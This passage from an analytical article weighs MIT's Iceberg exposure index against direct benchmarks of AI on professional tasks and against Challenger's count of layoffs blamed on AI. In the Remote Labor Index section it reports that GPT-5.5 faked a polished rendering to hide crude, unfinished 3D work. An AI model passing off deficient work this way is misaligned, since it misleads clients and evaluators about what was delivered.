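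If the team used either of these files, it compared two measures of similarity based on much the same O*NET descriptions. The two would agree even if no bookkeeper had ever become a payroll clerk. Chopra and colleagues do not name the file, and they may have used records of real job changes from another source and given the wrong reference. As published, though, the 85% is weak evidence that the profiles match how people change jobs.

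Even a sound version of this check would show only that O*NET describes human occupations well, which many labour economists would accept anyway. The main uncertainty is whether the index matches software to skills correctly, and data on career moves can't test that.

### The check against AI use in each state

The other check does use data about AI, from an Anthropic economic index that shows how much people in each state use the company's Claude models. Chopra and colleagues ranked the states by this measure and by the Surface Index, then divided each ranking into three groups, which they call leading, emerging and aspiring. They found that 69% of states fell into the same group in both rankings. Washington, California and Colorado lead on both measures, and Wyoming, Mississippi and Alaska are near the bottom on both.

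Some agreement would occur by chance. The paper reports 13 states in the leading group and 13 in the aspiring group. If the comparison covers the 50 states and the District of Columbia, that leaves 25 in the middle, and 69% agreement means 35 matches out of 51. Randomly assigning states to groups of these sizes would match 37% on average, while putting every state in the middle group would match 49%. The result is about halfway between random assignment and perfect agreement. The team matched eight and nine states in the two outer groups, clearly better than the three or four expected in each by chance.

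Anthropic's data originally sorted states into four groups. The team merged the two middle groups so that states near a boundary would affect the result less. This is reasonable, but it also makes agreement by chance more likely. With four equal groups, assigning states at random would produce only about 25% agreement.

The paper's counts are detailed enough to reconstruct the whole comparison, if both rankings have groups of 13, 25 and 13.

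| Claude use | Surface Index: leading | Surface Index: emerging | Surface Index: aspiring | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading | 8 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Emerging | 5 | 18 | 2 | 25 |
| Aspiring | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 13 | 25 | 13 | 51 |

Nine states, including Texas and North Carolina, are in a higher group on the Surface Index than on Claude use, and seven are in a lower one. Chopra and colleagues give these shares as 18% and 13%. They argue that the asymmetry "validates the Index as a leading indicator", because use has yet to catch up with exposure in more states than it has moved ahead.

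That argument does not work, because the asymmetry is only two states and the sorting method makes it almost meaningless. When both rankings place the same number of states in each group, every state that moves up must push another down. In the table, the index places nine states one group too high. It places five states one group too low and two states two groups too low, which also adds up to nine steps. The counts differ only because there are two states where people use Claude heavily but the Surface Index is among the lowest. To show that the index leads adoption, the team would need later usage data showing that Texas and North Carolina had moved up.

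Programmers also help explain the 69%, because they have been heavy users of Claude and the Surface Index is high where there are many of them. A ranking of states by technology workers per head, with no information about AI tools, might match Claude use just as well. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so the check cannot show whether the catalogue of 13,000 tools added anything.

The check covers only the Surface Index, so the 11.7% figure has no adoption check of its own. For work outside technology, Chopra and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence from elsewhere: IBM replaced human resources staff with AI, Salesforce stopped hiring for non-technical roles, and the consultancy McKinsey projected that 30% of financial tasks could be automated by 2030. The headline of the article they cite for Salesforce refers to engineers and lawyers, so at least some of those roles were technical.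 This evidence shows that AI has begun to affect office work in some places, but it cannot show whether 11.7% is a better estimate than 5% or 20%.

Chopra and colleagues concede part of this in their limitations section. They write that the career moves come from "human-only labor markets" and the usage data from the technology sector, so the two may not reflect how AI spreads elsewhere. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they treat the whole framework as validated.

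### The weak link with GDP

Chopra and colleagues also tested whether familiar economic statistics show the same pattern. They ranked the 50 states by GDP, income per head and unemployment in the second quarter of 2025, and compared each ranking with the two indices. They reported each result as an R², the share of the variation in one ranking that a straight-line relationship with the other explains. An R² of 1 would mean the rankings line up exactly, and 0 would mean they have no straight-line relationship.

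| Economic measure | R² with the Surface Index | R² with the Iceberg Index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GDP | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Income per head | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.03 |

States with large economies tend to have larger technology sectors, so GDP is somewhat related to the Surface Index. The team describes unemployment as moderately aligned with it too, but a value of 0.05 indicates a weak relationship. None of the three measures is strongly related to the Iceberg Index. Chopra and colleagues conclude that officials who watch only GDP and unemployment "will misjudge hidden exposure", and that states need a new measure.

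A low R² could mean that the index contains new information, or that the differences between states are mostly noise. Ranking hides how small those differences are, because it spaces the states evenly over 50 places whether they are ten points apart or a tenth of a point. If the scores fall within a narrow range, and Ohio's can differ by half a point within one paper, many states' ranks may be close to arbitrary and so have little relationship with GDP or anything else.

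The comparison with GDP was also an easy test to pass. The team appears to have used each state's total GDP, since it notes that Delaware and Utah score higher than California "despite much smaller economies". Total GDP mainly reflects a state's size, while the Iceberg Index is a share of wages. There was little reason to expect big states to have a larger share of their wages in bookkeeping or insurance than small ones.

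A better comparison would be with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual list of each state's occupations and what they pay. The index is built from that list, so simply adding up the wages in office and financial jobs might reproduce most of the ranking. In that case, the index would still be a convenient summary, but states could get nearly the same guidance from a table they already have. Any differences between the two rankings would show what matching tools to skills contributes. Repeating the matching with a different language model would also help, because a ranking that changed a great deal would be mostly noise.

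### The limits that the team acknowledges

Chopra and colleagues say their validation is correlational. Agreement with patterns of AI use raises confidence in the index, they write, but does not prove that exposure drives what happens to workers. State investment, infrastructure and regulation influence whether and how exposure affects them. In their FAQ, they add that even a high exposure score should not be read as automation, and that the index is "one input alongside other labor and economic data".

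Officials can't use the index, which the team calls a capability map, to predict how many residents will lose work, or when. Fortune (2025) mentioned separate MIT Sloan research covering 2010 to 2023, in which exposure to AI did not lead to broad net job losses and often went with faster growth in revenue and employment at the firms that adopted it. That period mostly predates the language models in the Iceberg study, so the research is a poor guide to their effects, but it shows that exposure can coincide with hiring.

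In its defence, the team writes, "Policymakers cannot wait for causal evidence of disruption before preparing responses," and calls the index the best available indicator of what is coming. Gizmodo's sceptical article *MIT Report Claims 11.7% of U.S. Labor Can Be Replaced* quoted the first remark and noted that such a striking result arrived when stockholders might want reassurance about their investments in AI.

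It is fair to argue against waiting, because retraining programmes take years to set up. In his later article, Chopra argues for measuring exposure earlier instead of trying to predict job losses more precisely. But the need to act early does not make this indicator accurate. Showing that it is the best available would require comparing it with other measures of AI exposure, several of which existed by 2025. Chopra and colleagues compare it only with GDP, income and unemployment, none of which was designed to measure exposure.

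Researchers could gather better evidence without waiting for layoffs. Usage data for accountants, claims handlers and purchasing staff would be enough to check adoption in the office work that makes up most of the 11.7%. Researchers could also run a sample of the catalogued tools on real invoices and count the errors. Economists do not appear to have published a detailed critique of the index, so these questions remain largely unanswered.

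### How state governments have used the index

Fortune attributed the claim that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah use the platform to inform their action plans to the MIT report, so the claim comes from the project itself. All three states have links to the project, which has co-authors in North Carolina and Utah and includes Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Their interest is therefore hardly an outside endorsement, though it does show that some officials find the index useful.

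Tennessee has gone furthest. Its Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council released its first action plan on 24 November 2025, two days before the study became national news, and submitted it to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers. State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025) describes the plan as a roadmap for the responsible and effective use of AI in government, education and industry. MIT Media Lab says the state "formally adopted" the index in this plan, but that wording may overstate the state's commitment. The council is advisory, and a monitoring framework commits the state to tracking the index without deciding how it will respond to changes.

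It is harder to tell how much the index influenced policy in the other two states, North Carolina and Utah. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology has published a strategy with 17 goals under the headings Protect, Prepare and Transform, which addresses AI's effect on the workforce among other concerns. Utah's governor signed an executive order on 30 October 2026 that sets standards for AI in state agencies and covers training for workers, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state had announced a task force on what it calls "pro-human" AI that February.

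The published results may also be of little use to state training departments. Tennessee's score of 11.6% is almost the same as the national figure, and knowing that its state is average does not help a department much. It would need to know which occupations in which towns account for the exposure, and whether the people in them could move to other work nearby. The team's model includes such records for 3,000 counties, but the paper reports results only for whole states. The planned extension to ZIP codes would supply the missing detail, but it would also make matching errors matter more. A small town may depend on two or three occupations, so wrongly crediting a tool with one skill could change the town's score considerably.

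## What direct tests of AI on work tasks show

Unlike Chopra and colleagues, several teams have given AI models work tasks and graded the results. The best models' latest scores on the main tests range from 15.8% to 84.9%. The tests differ in the tasks they include and in how good a result must be to count as a success.

### The "rising tide" study

The broadest test comes from FutureTech, an MIT research group separate from Project Iceberg. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways AI could get better at work. In a "crashing wave", models go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them within a few releases, so the people who do those tasks get little warning. In a "rising tide", models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

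The team started from O*NET, as the Iceberg study did. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model might cut the time a worker needs by at least 10%, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do the work. The team gave the examples to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and asked for answers of no more than 700 words.

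The team used the survey platform Prolific to recruit graders in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader read five models' answers to the same example without being told that AI had written them. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer met the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The July 2026 version of the paper has nearly 61,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. The team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because many participants failed attention checks, rushed or contradicted themselves.

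Across all the models, 60% of answers scored 7 or higher, 49.7% scored 8 or higher, and 27% scored 9. Legal work had the lowest success rate at the minimum standard, 49.8%, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest, 69.0%. Office and administrative support, the group that includes bookkeeping clerks, had a rate of 63.9%. The team tested only work that a model can do in text, so the repair figure covers tasks like troubleshooting advice and documentation, not physical repairs.

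Success rates fell slowly as tasks got longer. On the study's fitted curve, models succeed at about 68% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 62% of those that take 100 minutes and 55% of those that take 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. METR, a research organisation that tests AI mostly on software and research tasks, found a much steeper decline. With METR's slope, a model that managed 62% of the 100-minute tasks would manage about 83% of the ten-minute tasks and only 35% of the 1,000-minute ones. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of work explains most of the difference. A memo can be good enough in many ways, whereas a software bug is either fixed or not.

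The design may also flatten the curve. A week-long task that fits into a 150-word description and a 700-word answer has probably lost much of what made it take a week. The team counters that graders confirmed the examples were representative, and that a word limit should hurt long tasks more than short ones, which would make the curve steeper. Both effects are plausible, and the study can't separate them.

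The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that, if that pace continues, the best models will complete 88% to 97% of the tasks to the minimum standard by 2030, and 85% to 96% to the standard of an average worker. They call these figures an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may become too expensive to sustain. The rates are also less impressive for an employer who needs reliability, because the fitted curve never reached an 80% success rate for tasks longer than about five minutes during the period studied.

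Many readers will know older numbers from the study's first version. In April 2026, Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reported that success had risen from roughly 50% in 2024 to 65% in 2025 and could reach 80% to 95% by 2029. The first version used about 17,000 ratings. The newer version uses more than three times as many and shows a higher starting level and a smaller gain, about ten points instead of 15. Both versions conclude that progress is gradual. Neither includes a model newer than August 2025, so the success rates describe systems now well over a year old.

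### Documents and files: GDPval and APEX

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses working files as well as text. It covers 44 well-paid occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and at least 60% of the work in each occupation is digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, the model takes the role of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a client as a spreadsheet, using a price list and international standards that it must look up.

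For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the AI and a human expert, and judged which was better or called a tie. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for that model. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a stronger model later that year, leave out GDPval, so the April figure is the most recent official one.

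Two equally good professionals compared on the same tasks would each win or tie at least half the time, so a score of 47.6% was already close to parity. At 84.9%, graders usually preferred the AI's work or rated the two equal. The score does not show how bad the AI's work was in the other 15% of comparisons, because a slightly dull slide deck and a quote with the wrong price each count as one loss. Some of the judgements are also a matter of taste, since human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

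GDPval is easier than office work in one important way, because each request contains the full context. In an office, someone first has to work out what the client wants and which price list is current. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

The company Mercor, which hires professionals to build tests for AI, runs a family of tests called APEX, the AI Productivity Index. The 2025 test covers four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, lawyer at a large firm and primary care doctor. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version with 400 cases, on which GPT-5 had the top score, 67.0%.

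Mercor then made the test more like a real office. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) sets 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law in which the model must find what it needs among files and programs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The folder includes papers on an unrelated client and on other countries' privacy rules. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. By the end of September, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page with 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. Mercor had moved to version 1.1 of the test by then, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to account for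 a rise of about 50 points.

### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has the most demanding standard. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought past work from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, along with the briefs and input files. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half took less than 11.5 hours.

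Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six of the 240. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One deliverable was an eight-second video, though the client had asked for eight minutes.

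By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the top score, 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, the figure first published. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects.

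Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%, because the testers also gave the models much more help. The original runs were limited to one hour, according to Brand and Burnham, and $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In the July round, each project could take up to 24 hours, on a computer with more than 30 professional programs installed. A second AI agent criticised the work like a demanding client and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 a project, and the other two models had $50. The latest score is therefore a better estimate of what AI can do, and the earlier one probably understated what AI could do even then.

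### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | What the AI has to produce | Average time for a person | Who grades it | First top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| "Rising tide" study | A written answer | 10.6 hours | Workers in the occupation | 60% (early 2024) | Over 70% (2025) |
| GDPval | Documents and other files | 7 hours | Professionals, against human work | 47.6% (2025) | 84.9% (April 2026) |
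| APEX-Agents | Mostly a text answer, drawn from many files | 2 hours | An AI model with a checklist | 24.0% (January 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | 28.9 hours | Three evaluators, against human work | 2.5% (2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

(The "rising tide" scores are for tasks of about an hour and a half.)

The greater length of freelance projects seems a poor explanation for the low score at the bottom of the table, though Brand and Burnham, who compared three of the tests in February 2026, mention it as one reason. At that time the best score was 74% on GDPval and 30% on APEX-Agents, even though the APEX-Agents tasks are shorter. When the Center for AI Safety sorted its own projects by how long they had taken a person, the models did no worse on the long ones. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person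 hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could write down quickly. This is consistent with Mertens and colleagues' finding that success on written tasks falls only slightly as the tasks get longer.

The type of output seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, which language models do well, while the freelance projects mostly require images, video, sound and 3D models. A model can check a memo by rereading it, but to correct an animation it has to watch the result, notice that the voice and picture are out of sync, and fix the problem in editing software. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their own work in this way.

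A complete project also gives the AI more chances to fail. If an agent gets each of a commission's ten parts right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. The same work would score 90% if graded part by part, but 35% if graded on whether the client would accept the whole commission. Real errors are rarely independent, and a client may forgive a small one, but the two scores would still differ.

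The choice of grader can also change the result. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. But the judge put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human evaluators had found 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was crude and unfinished. APEX-Agents also uses an AI grader, but its scores are probably more trustworthy because the grader checks answers against a list of specific facts, which is much easier than judging a design.

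None of the tests covers a whole job. The AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one result, with no meetings, changes of mind or colleagues to consult. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI got perfect scores, people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do, instead of being replaced outright. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that need conversation with the client, so 15.8% is not the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

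### One occupation under three standards

The Iceberg Index would count a skill as soon as a suitable tool existed. Mertens and colleagues test whether an experienced worker would accept one answer from an AI, and the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the finished commission. These standards can differ widely, as they do for an architect's work.

Suppose a connector lets a language model draw in an architect's design program. Under the Iceberg rule, that could be enough to count the relevant design skills as automatable and the matching share of architects' pay as exposed. The paper gives no score for architects, so the size of that share is unknown.

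In the "rising tide" study, models produced acceptable answers to 55.1% of the written tasks in architecture and engineering. An architect might save time by using such an answer as a draft specification or a letter to a planning office, but nobody could build from it.

One project in the Remote Labor Index asks for a dimensioned floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, all based on a scanned plan, site photographs and measurements. Of the three models in the July round, Fable 5 did the best work, with the most accurate plan and the most detailed 3D model. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client would still not have accepted the work as finished. An occupation can therefore count as exposed in the MIT study's index, and models can produce usable text for it more than half the time, while its clients still need to hire a person.

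Chopra and colleagues anticipated the comparison with GDPval and APEX, arguing that such tests measure what a model can do on isolated tasks, while their index shows where packaged tools could affect work. A model may do well in a test and change nothing until someone builds it into a product that firms can install. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but the index doesn't measure whether an installed product does the work well. An employer would want both kinds of evidence before cutting a post.

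The tests lend some support to the index's assumption that a skill AI shows in one field carries over to others. In the "rising tide" study, success rates in all 22 groups of occupations were between 49.8% and 69.0%, so models that could write acceptable text for one group could generally do so for the rest. This evidence covers only text, and the freelance projects show that the same models can be much weaker when the job calls for a drawing or a video.

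### How the 11.7% has aged

The team catalogued its tools in 2025, when the best agents could finish 2.5% of the freelance projects. The top score has since risen more than sixfold, and models have improved quickly on office tasks too. A recomputed index would very likely be higher than 11.7%, but it would not rise in proportion to these scores because of how it is calculated.

The biggest increase would probably come from skills that had no suitable tool in 2025, when a language model usually needed a purpose-built connector to use other software. Newer models can look at a screen, click and type, so they can operate many ordinary programs without one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, with credit for partly completed tasks. It also reports a score of 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3% for the previous model. If the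 team now counted every program that a model can operate, the catalogue would grow well beyond 13,000 entries. Exposure would rise most in occupations that depend on specialised software, such as engineering, architecture and design. The Surface Index could also rise, because tools covered only about a third of computing work by wage value in the earlier estimate.

The index might not change when AI improves at a skill that already had a tool. If the study counts each skill only as covered or not covered, invoice software that goes from getting 70% of invoices right to 99% adds nothing, even though that improvement might persuade a firm to rely on it. The improvement would raise the index only if the study scores skills on a scale.

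Physical work would still count as unexposed unless the team added robots to the analysis. The index could even fall if employers cut many exposed jobs, because those jobs would then make up a smaller share of national pay.

A figure calculated from the direct tests should not replace the 11.7%. Mertens and colleagues' first filter kept 62.6% of O*NET's tasks, and models succeeded on 60% of the examples. Multiplying the two gives about 38%, but that figure ignores wages and the time tasks take, and for most of the tasks the examples cover only the part that a model can do in text.

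The team had not replaced the 2025 estimate by February 2026, when the MIT Media Lab repeated it. They plan to add test results to the index, which would deal with its main weakness, but the new estimate would depend heavily on which test they chose. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), published in November 2026, tested AI on expert work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. The researchers deliberately left out insurance, real estate and government, so the test missed much of the routine office work where the Iceberg study finds exposure.

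## How employers' statements became a count of 54,836 job cuts

Challenger's figure of 54,836 job cuts is based on the reasons employers give, whereas the Iceberg Index and the direct tests of AI are based on what software can do. The trade publication Human Resources Director points out in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the count does not independently measure what drove each cut.

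### How the firm compiles its count

Accounts of the firm's sources differ. CME Group says the report is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, while the blog Statistical Ideas (2014) describes it as company news that the firm compiles into a statistical table. The firm may well use both. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) says the firm tracked nearly 450 separate job-cut plans that month, which works out at about 340 jobs per plan.

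Challenger counts jobs that employers plan to cut, whereas people claim unemployment benefit after they lose a job. CME Group is therefore misleading when it calls the report basically a rehash of the weekly figures on benefit claims. CME Group also notes that the total can include vacant posts that employers eliminate and hiring plans they withdraw. It is unclear whether Challenger leaves out foreign positions when a US multinational announces a worldwide cut.

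A layoff plan seems to stay in the count even if the employer later drops it, since O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an entry in a handbook of economic indicators, states that the firm does not revise published data. Moeller (2009), in *Challenger Layoffs Remained High*, found that over the previous ten years announced cuts had an inverse correlation of 67% with changes in payroll employment, so employment tended to weaken when announcements rose. This supports using the total as an economic indicator, but it cannot show whether the reasons given for the cuts are true.

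Challenger sorted the 2025 cuts under 28 headings, from bankruptcy to natural disaster. The numbers under these headings add up to the year's total, so each job cut is counted under only one reason. This is simple when an employer gives one clear cause. In January 2026, UPS said it would cut 30,000 jobs after severing ties with Amazon, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month lists 30,784 cuts under "contract loss". But Pinterest and the chemical manufacturer Dow attributed layoffs that month only partly to AI, according to CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026). Challenger has to choose one reason for such layoffs or split them between several, and it does not explain in its monthly reports how it decides.

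The firm began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023, starting in May according to The Irish Times (2026). Employers cited AI for 16,989 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined, so 2025 accounts for 76% of the three-year total. Such a short record makes it hard to tell whether more employers were replacing people with AI or more were willing to say so.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted job cuts for which employers cited AI, but its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) describes them inconsistently. It uses "cited for" for the 142 cuts in December and, in the next sentence, "responsible for" for the year's 54,836 layoff plans, which overstates what the firm counted.

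### The 2025 total by reason

AI ranked sixth among the reasons for cuts in 2025. The table shows the five larger categories and two others that could contain AI-related cuts.

| Reason | Announced cuts in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---:|---:|
| DOGE actions | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
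| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| No reason provided | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| All other reasons | 155,959 | 12.9% |
| Total | 1,206,374 | 100% |

DOGE is the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and its row covers federal employees and contractors. Those cuts were unusual, and they lower AI's share of the total. Employers cited AI for 6.0% of the year's other cuts.

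### October's jump and two misprints

More than half of the year's AI-attributed cuts came in October. The firm recorded 17,375 from January to September, or about 1,900 a month, and then 31,039 in October alone. The October report gives that figure in both its text and its table, and it fits the running totals, which suggests the jump is not an error. Fortune (2025) reported over 17,000 AI cuts through September, and Challenger's total through October was 48,414. November added 6,280, which brought the total to 54,694 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) for that month, and December added 142, for a full-year total of 54,836.

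CME Group printed the October figure as 31,309, with two digits swapped. The correct figure is 31,039, which matches the 20.3% of October's cuts that CME Group itself reports for AI.

Some outlets gave the annual figure as 54,883. TelecomLive's *AI layoffs in 2025 crossed 50,000* (2025) credits the number to Challenger via the broadcaster CNBC, and IBTimes UK's *Did AI Take Over 50000 Jobs in 2025* also gives it. But Communicate's *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (2025), which also relies on CNBC, has "nearly 55,000". Challenger's reports for October, November and December do not contain 54,883. It can't be a miscopied 54,836, since TelecomLive published it in 2025 and Challenger released the annual total on 8 January 2026. Its origin is unclear, though someone may have misread 54,694. The difference is too small to affect any argument about AI and jobs.

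A few very large announcements probably caused October's jump, since it is unlikely that hundreds of employers discovered in the same month that AI could do their staff's work. Georgia and Washington accounted for 57% of all cuts announced that October, which suggests a handful of big companies, because Challenger sometimes lists a cut under the state where the employer has its headquarters. If so few announcements make up so much of the annual total, that total depends heavily on how Challenger classified each one.

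### Why the count may be too high

Many economists suspect employers of AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. The suspicion was widespread by early 2026, when *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) connected it with findings from the Yale Budget Lab.

The consultancy Oxford Economics concluded in a report on 7 January 2026 that "firms don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale", as Lichtenberg reported in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (2026). It suspected some companies of presenting layoffs as good news. Investors may think a company is ahead of its competitors if it says it is reorganising around AI, rather than admitting that it hired too many people or that its customers are buying less.

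Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that employers have tried to please investors this way before. Share prices used to rise on news of layoffs, so some firms announced "phantom layoffs" they never carried out, until investors noticed. He advised people to read past the headlines of AI announcements. According to Cappelli, companies actually say, "We expect that AI will cover this work." He said they hadn't done it and were "just hoping."

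Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the firm that compiles the count, said in the January 2026 report that it was difficult to say how much AI was affecting layoffs, and that "the market appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) that he was very sceptical of reading much into headline layoff notices, because companies are under pressure to tell investors and boards that they are adopting AI.

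These arguments establish a plausible motive, but none of the critics estimates how many of the 54,836 cuts had other causes. It could be a tenth of them or nearly all.

Oxford Economics' one piece of evidence beyond motive was that growth in output per worker had slowed, when it should have sped up if AI were replacing labour at scale. This is a reasonable test of whether AI is transforming the whole economy, but it can't be used to judge Challenger's count, because the 54,836 cuts amount to about 0.04% of the 151 million workers in the Iceberg study. Even if AI had taken over all the jobs cut, national productivity statistics would not visibly change.

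Some cuts may also be related to AI even if AI isn't doing anyone's work. A company that spends heavily on data centres may cut payroll to help fund them. Fortune (2026) quoted the view that among the big spenders, "job cuts are funding AI expenditures". According to CME Group, Andy Challenger said something similar in April 2026, that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. An employer that cuts jobs for this reason can honestly cite AI, so the cuts are neither AI washing nor displacement.

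### What companies said about their own cuts

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, has said that AI enabled the company to eliminate thousands of customer support roles, according to NewsNation. This is one of the clearest claims that AI already does work that employees used to do. It is believable for customer support, where many questions are routine and a company can see how many of them the software resolves. But Salesforce also sells AI software for customer service, so the claim helps advertise its products. To judge how much of the work AI has taken over, outsiders would need to know how many enquiries it resolves without help and whether customers are as satisfied as before.

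Amazon's statements are much less clear. The company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 as it increased its investment in AI. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had earlier predicted that Amazon would reduce its corporate workforce as it gained efficiency from AI, according to Carrier Management's coverage of later layoffs (2026). But when analysts asked about the October cuts a few days after the announcement, Jassy said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reports. He blamed culture and the layers of management that build up when a company grows quickly.

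Amazon did grow quickly, from about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 to around 1.6 million during the pandemic. But most of them are blue-collar workers, so the figures do not show how overstaffed its offices were. Its capital spending, which includes data centres, rose from $53 billion in 2023 to $133 billion in 2025, and Jassy has promised about $200 billion for 2026. Saving money for AI could therefore have been part of the reason for the cuts, even if AI was not yet doing the work.

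Challenger does not show how it classified Amazon's 14,000 job cuts in October. "Restructuring" would best fit the explanation given by Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, but Challenger recorded only 7,588 cuts under that heading that month, so it must have put at least some of Amazon's elsewhere. If it counted all 14,000 under AI, they make up about a quarter of the AI total for 2025, even though Jassy has said that AI was not really the reason.

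In January 2026 Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts. Challenger can't have attributed all of them to AI, because its AI total for the month was only 7,624. Andy Challenger said the cuts appeared to be due more to over-hiring and the removal of management layers than to AI. The firm evidently does not count every layoff at a company that talks about AI as an AI layoff. One of the people Amazon laid off, N. Lee Plumb, had led his team's efforts to adopt AI and was among the top users of the company's AI coding tool. His case shows that laid-off employees may know little about why they were let go.

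The Irish Times reported that Oracle, another software company, had cut 21,000 roles in 2026 because of increased investment in AI. A former employee told the newspaper that managers had pressed staff to use AI, and that they were helping to train something that would "ultimately replace us". If she was right, Oracle cut her job before the replacement was ready, in the hope that AI would do the work later, as in Cappelli's description. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper.

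Challenger's table can list job cuts by all of these employers under AI. A support agent laid off because a chatbot now answers customers' questions adds one to the AI total, and so does an engineer laid off to help pay for a data centre.

### Why the count may be too low

The count leaves out many employers that never announce their layoffs. US law requires employers with at least 100 workers to give notice of large layoffs, according to *About the data*, a guide from Kadoa, a company that collects these notices. Employers must file a notice when they lay off 500 or more people, or 50 to 499 if that is at least a third of the workers at the site. A company could therefore lay off 390 of the 1,200 people in an office without filing one. Some states do not publish the notices they receive.

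Layoffs of fewer than 50 people also rose from well under half of all layoffs in the mid-2010s to more than half by 2025, according to an analysis by the jobs website Glassdoor reported in Fortune (2025). AI might reduce jobs through such small layoffs, because a tool that takes over part of everyone's work lets a manager do without two or three people at a time. The manager may also leave a vacancy unfilled, which can be displacement too but gives the company nothing to announce.

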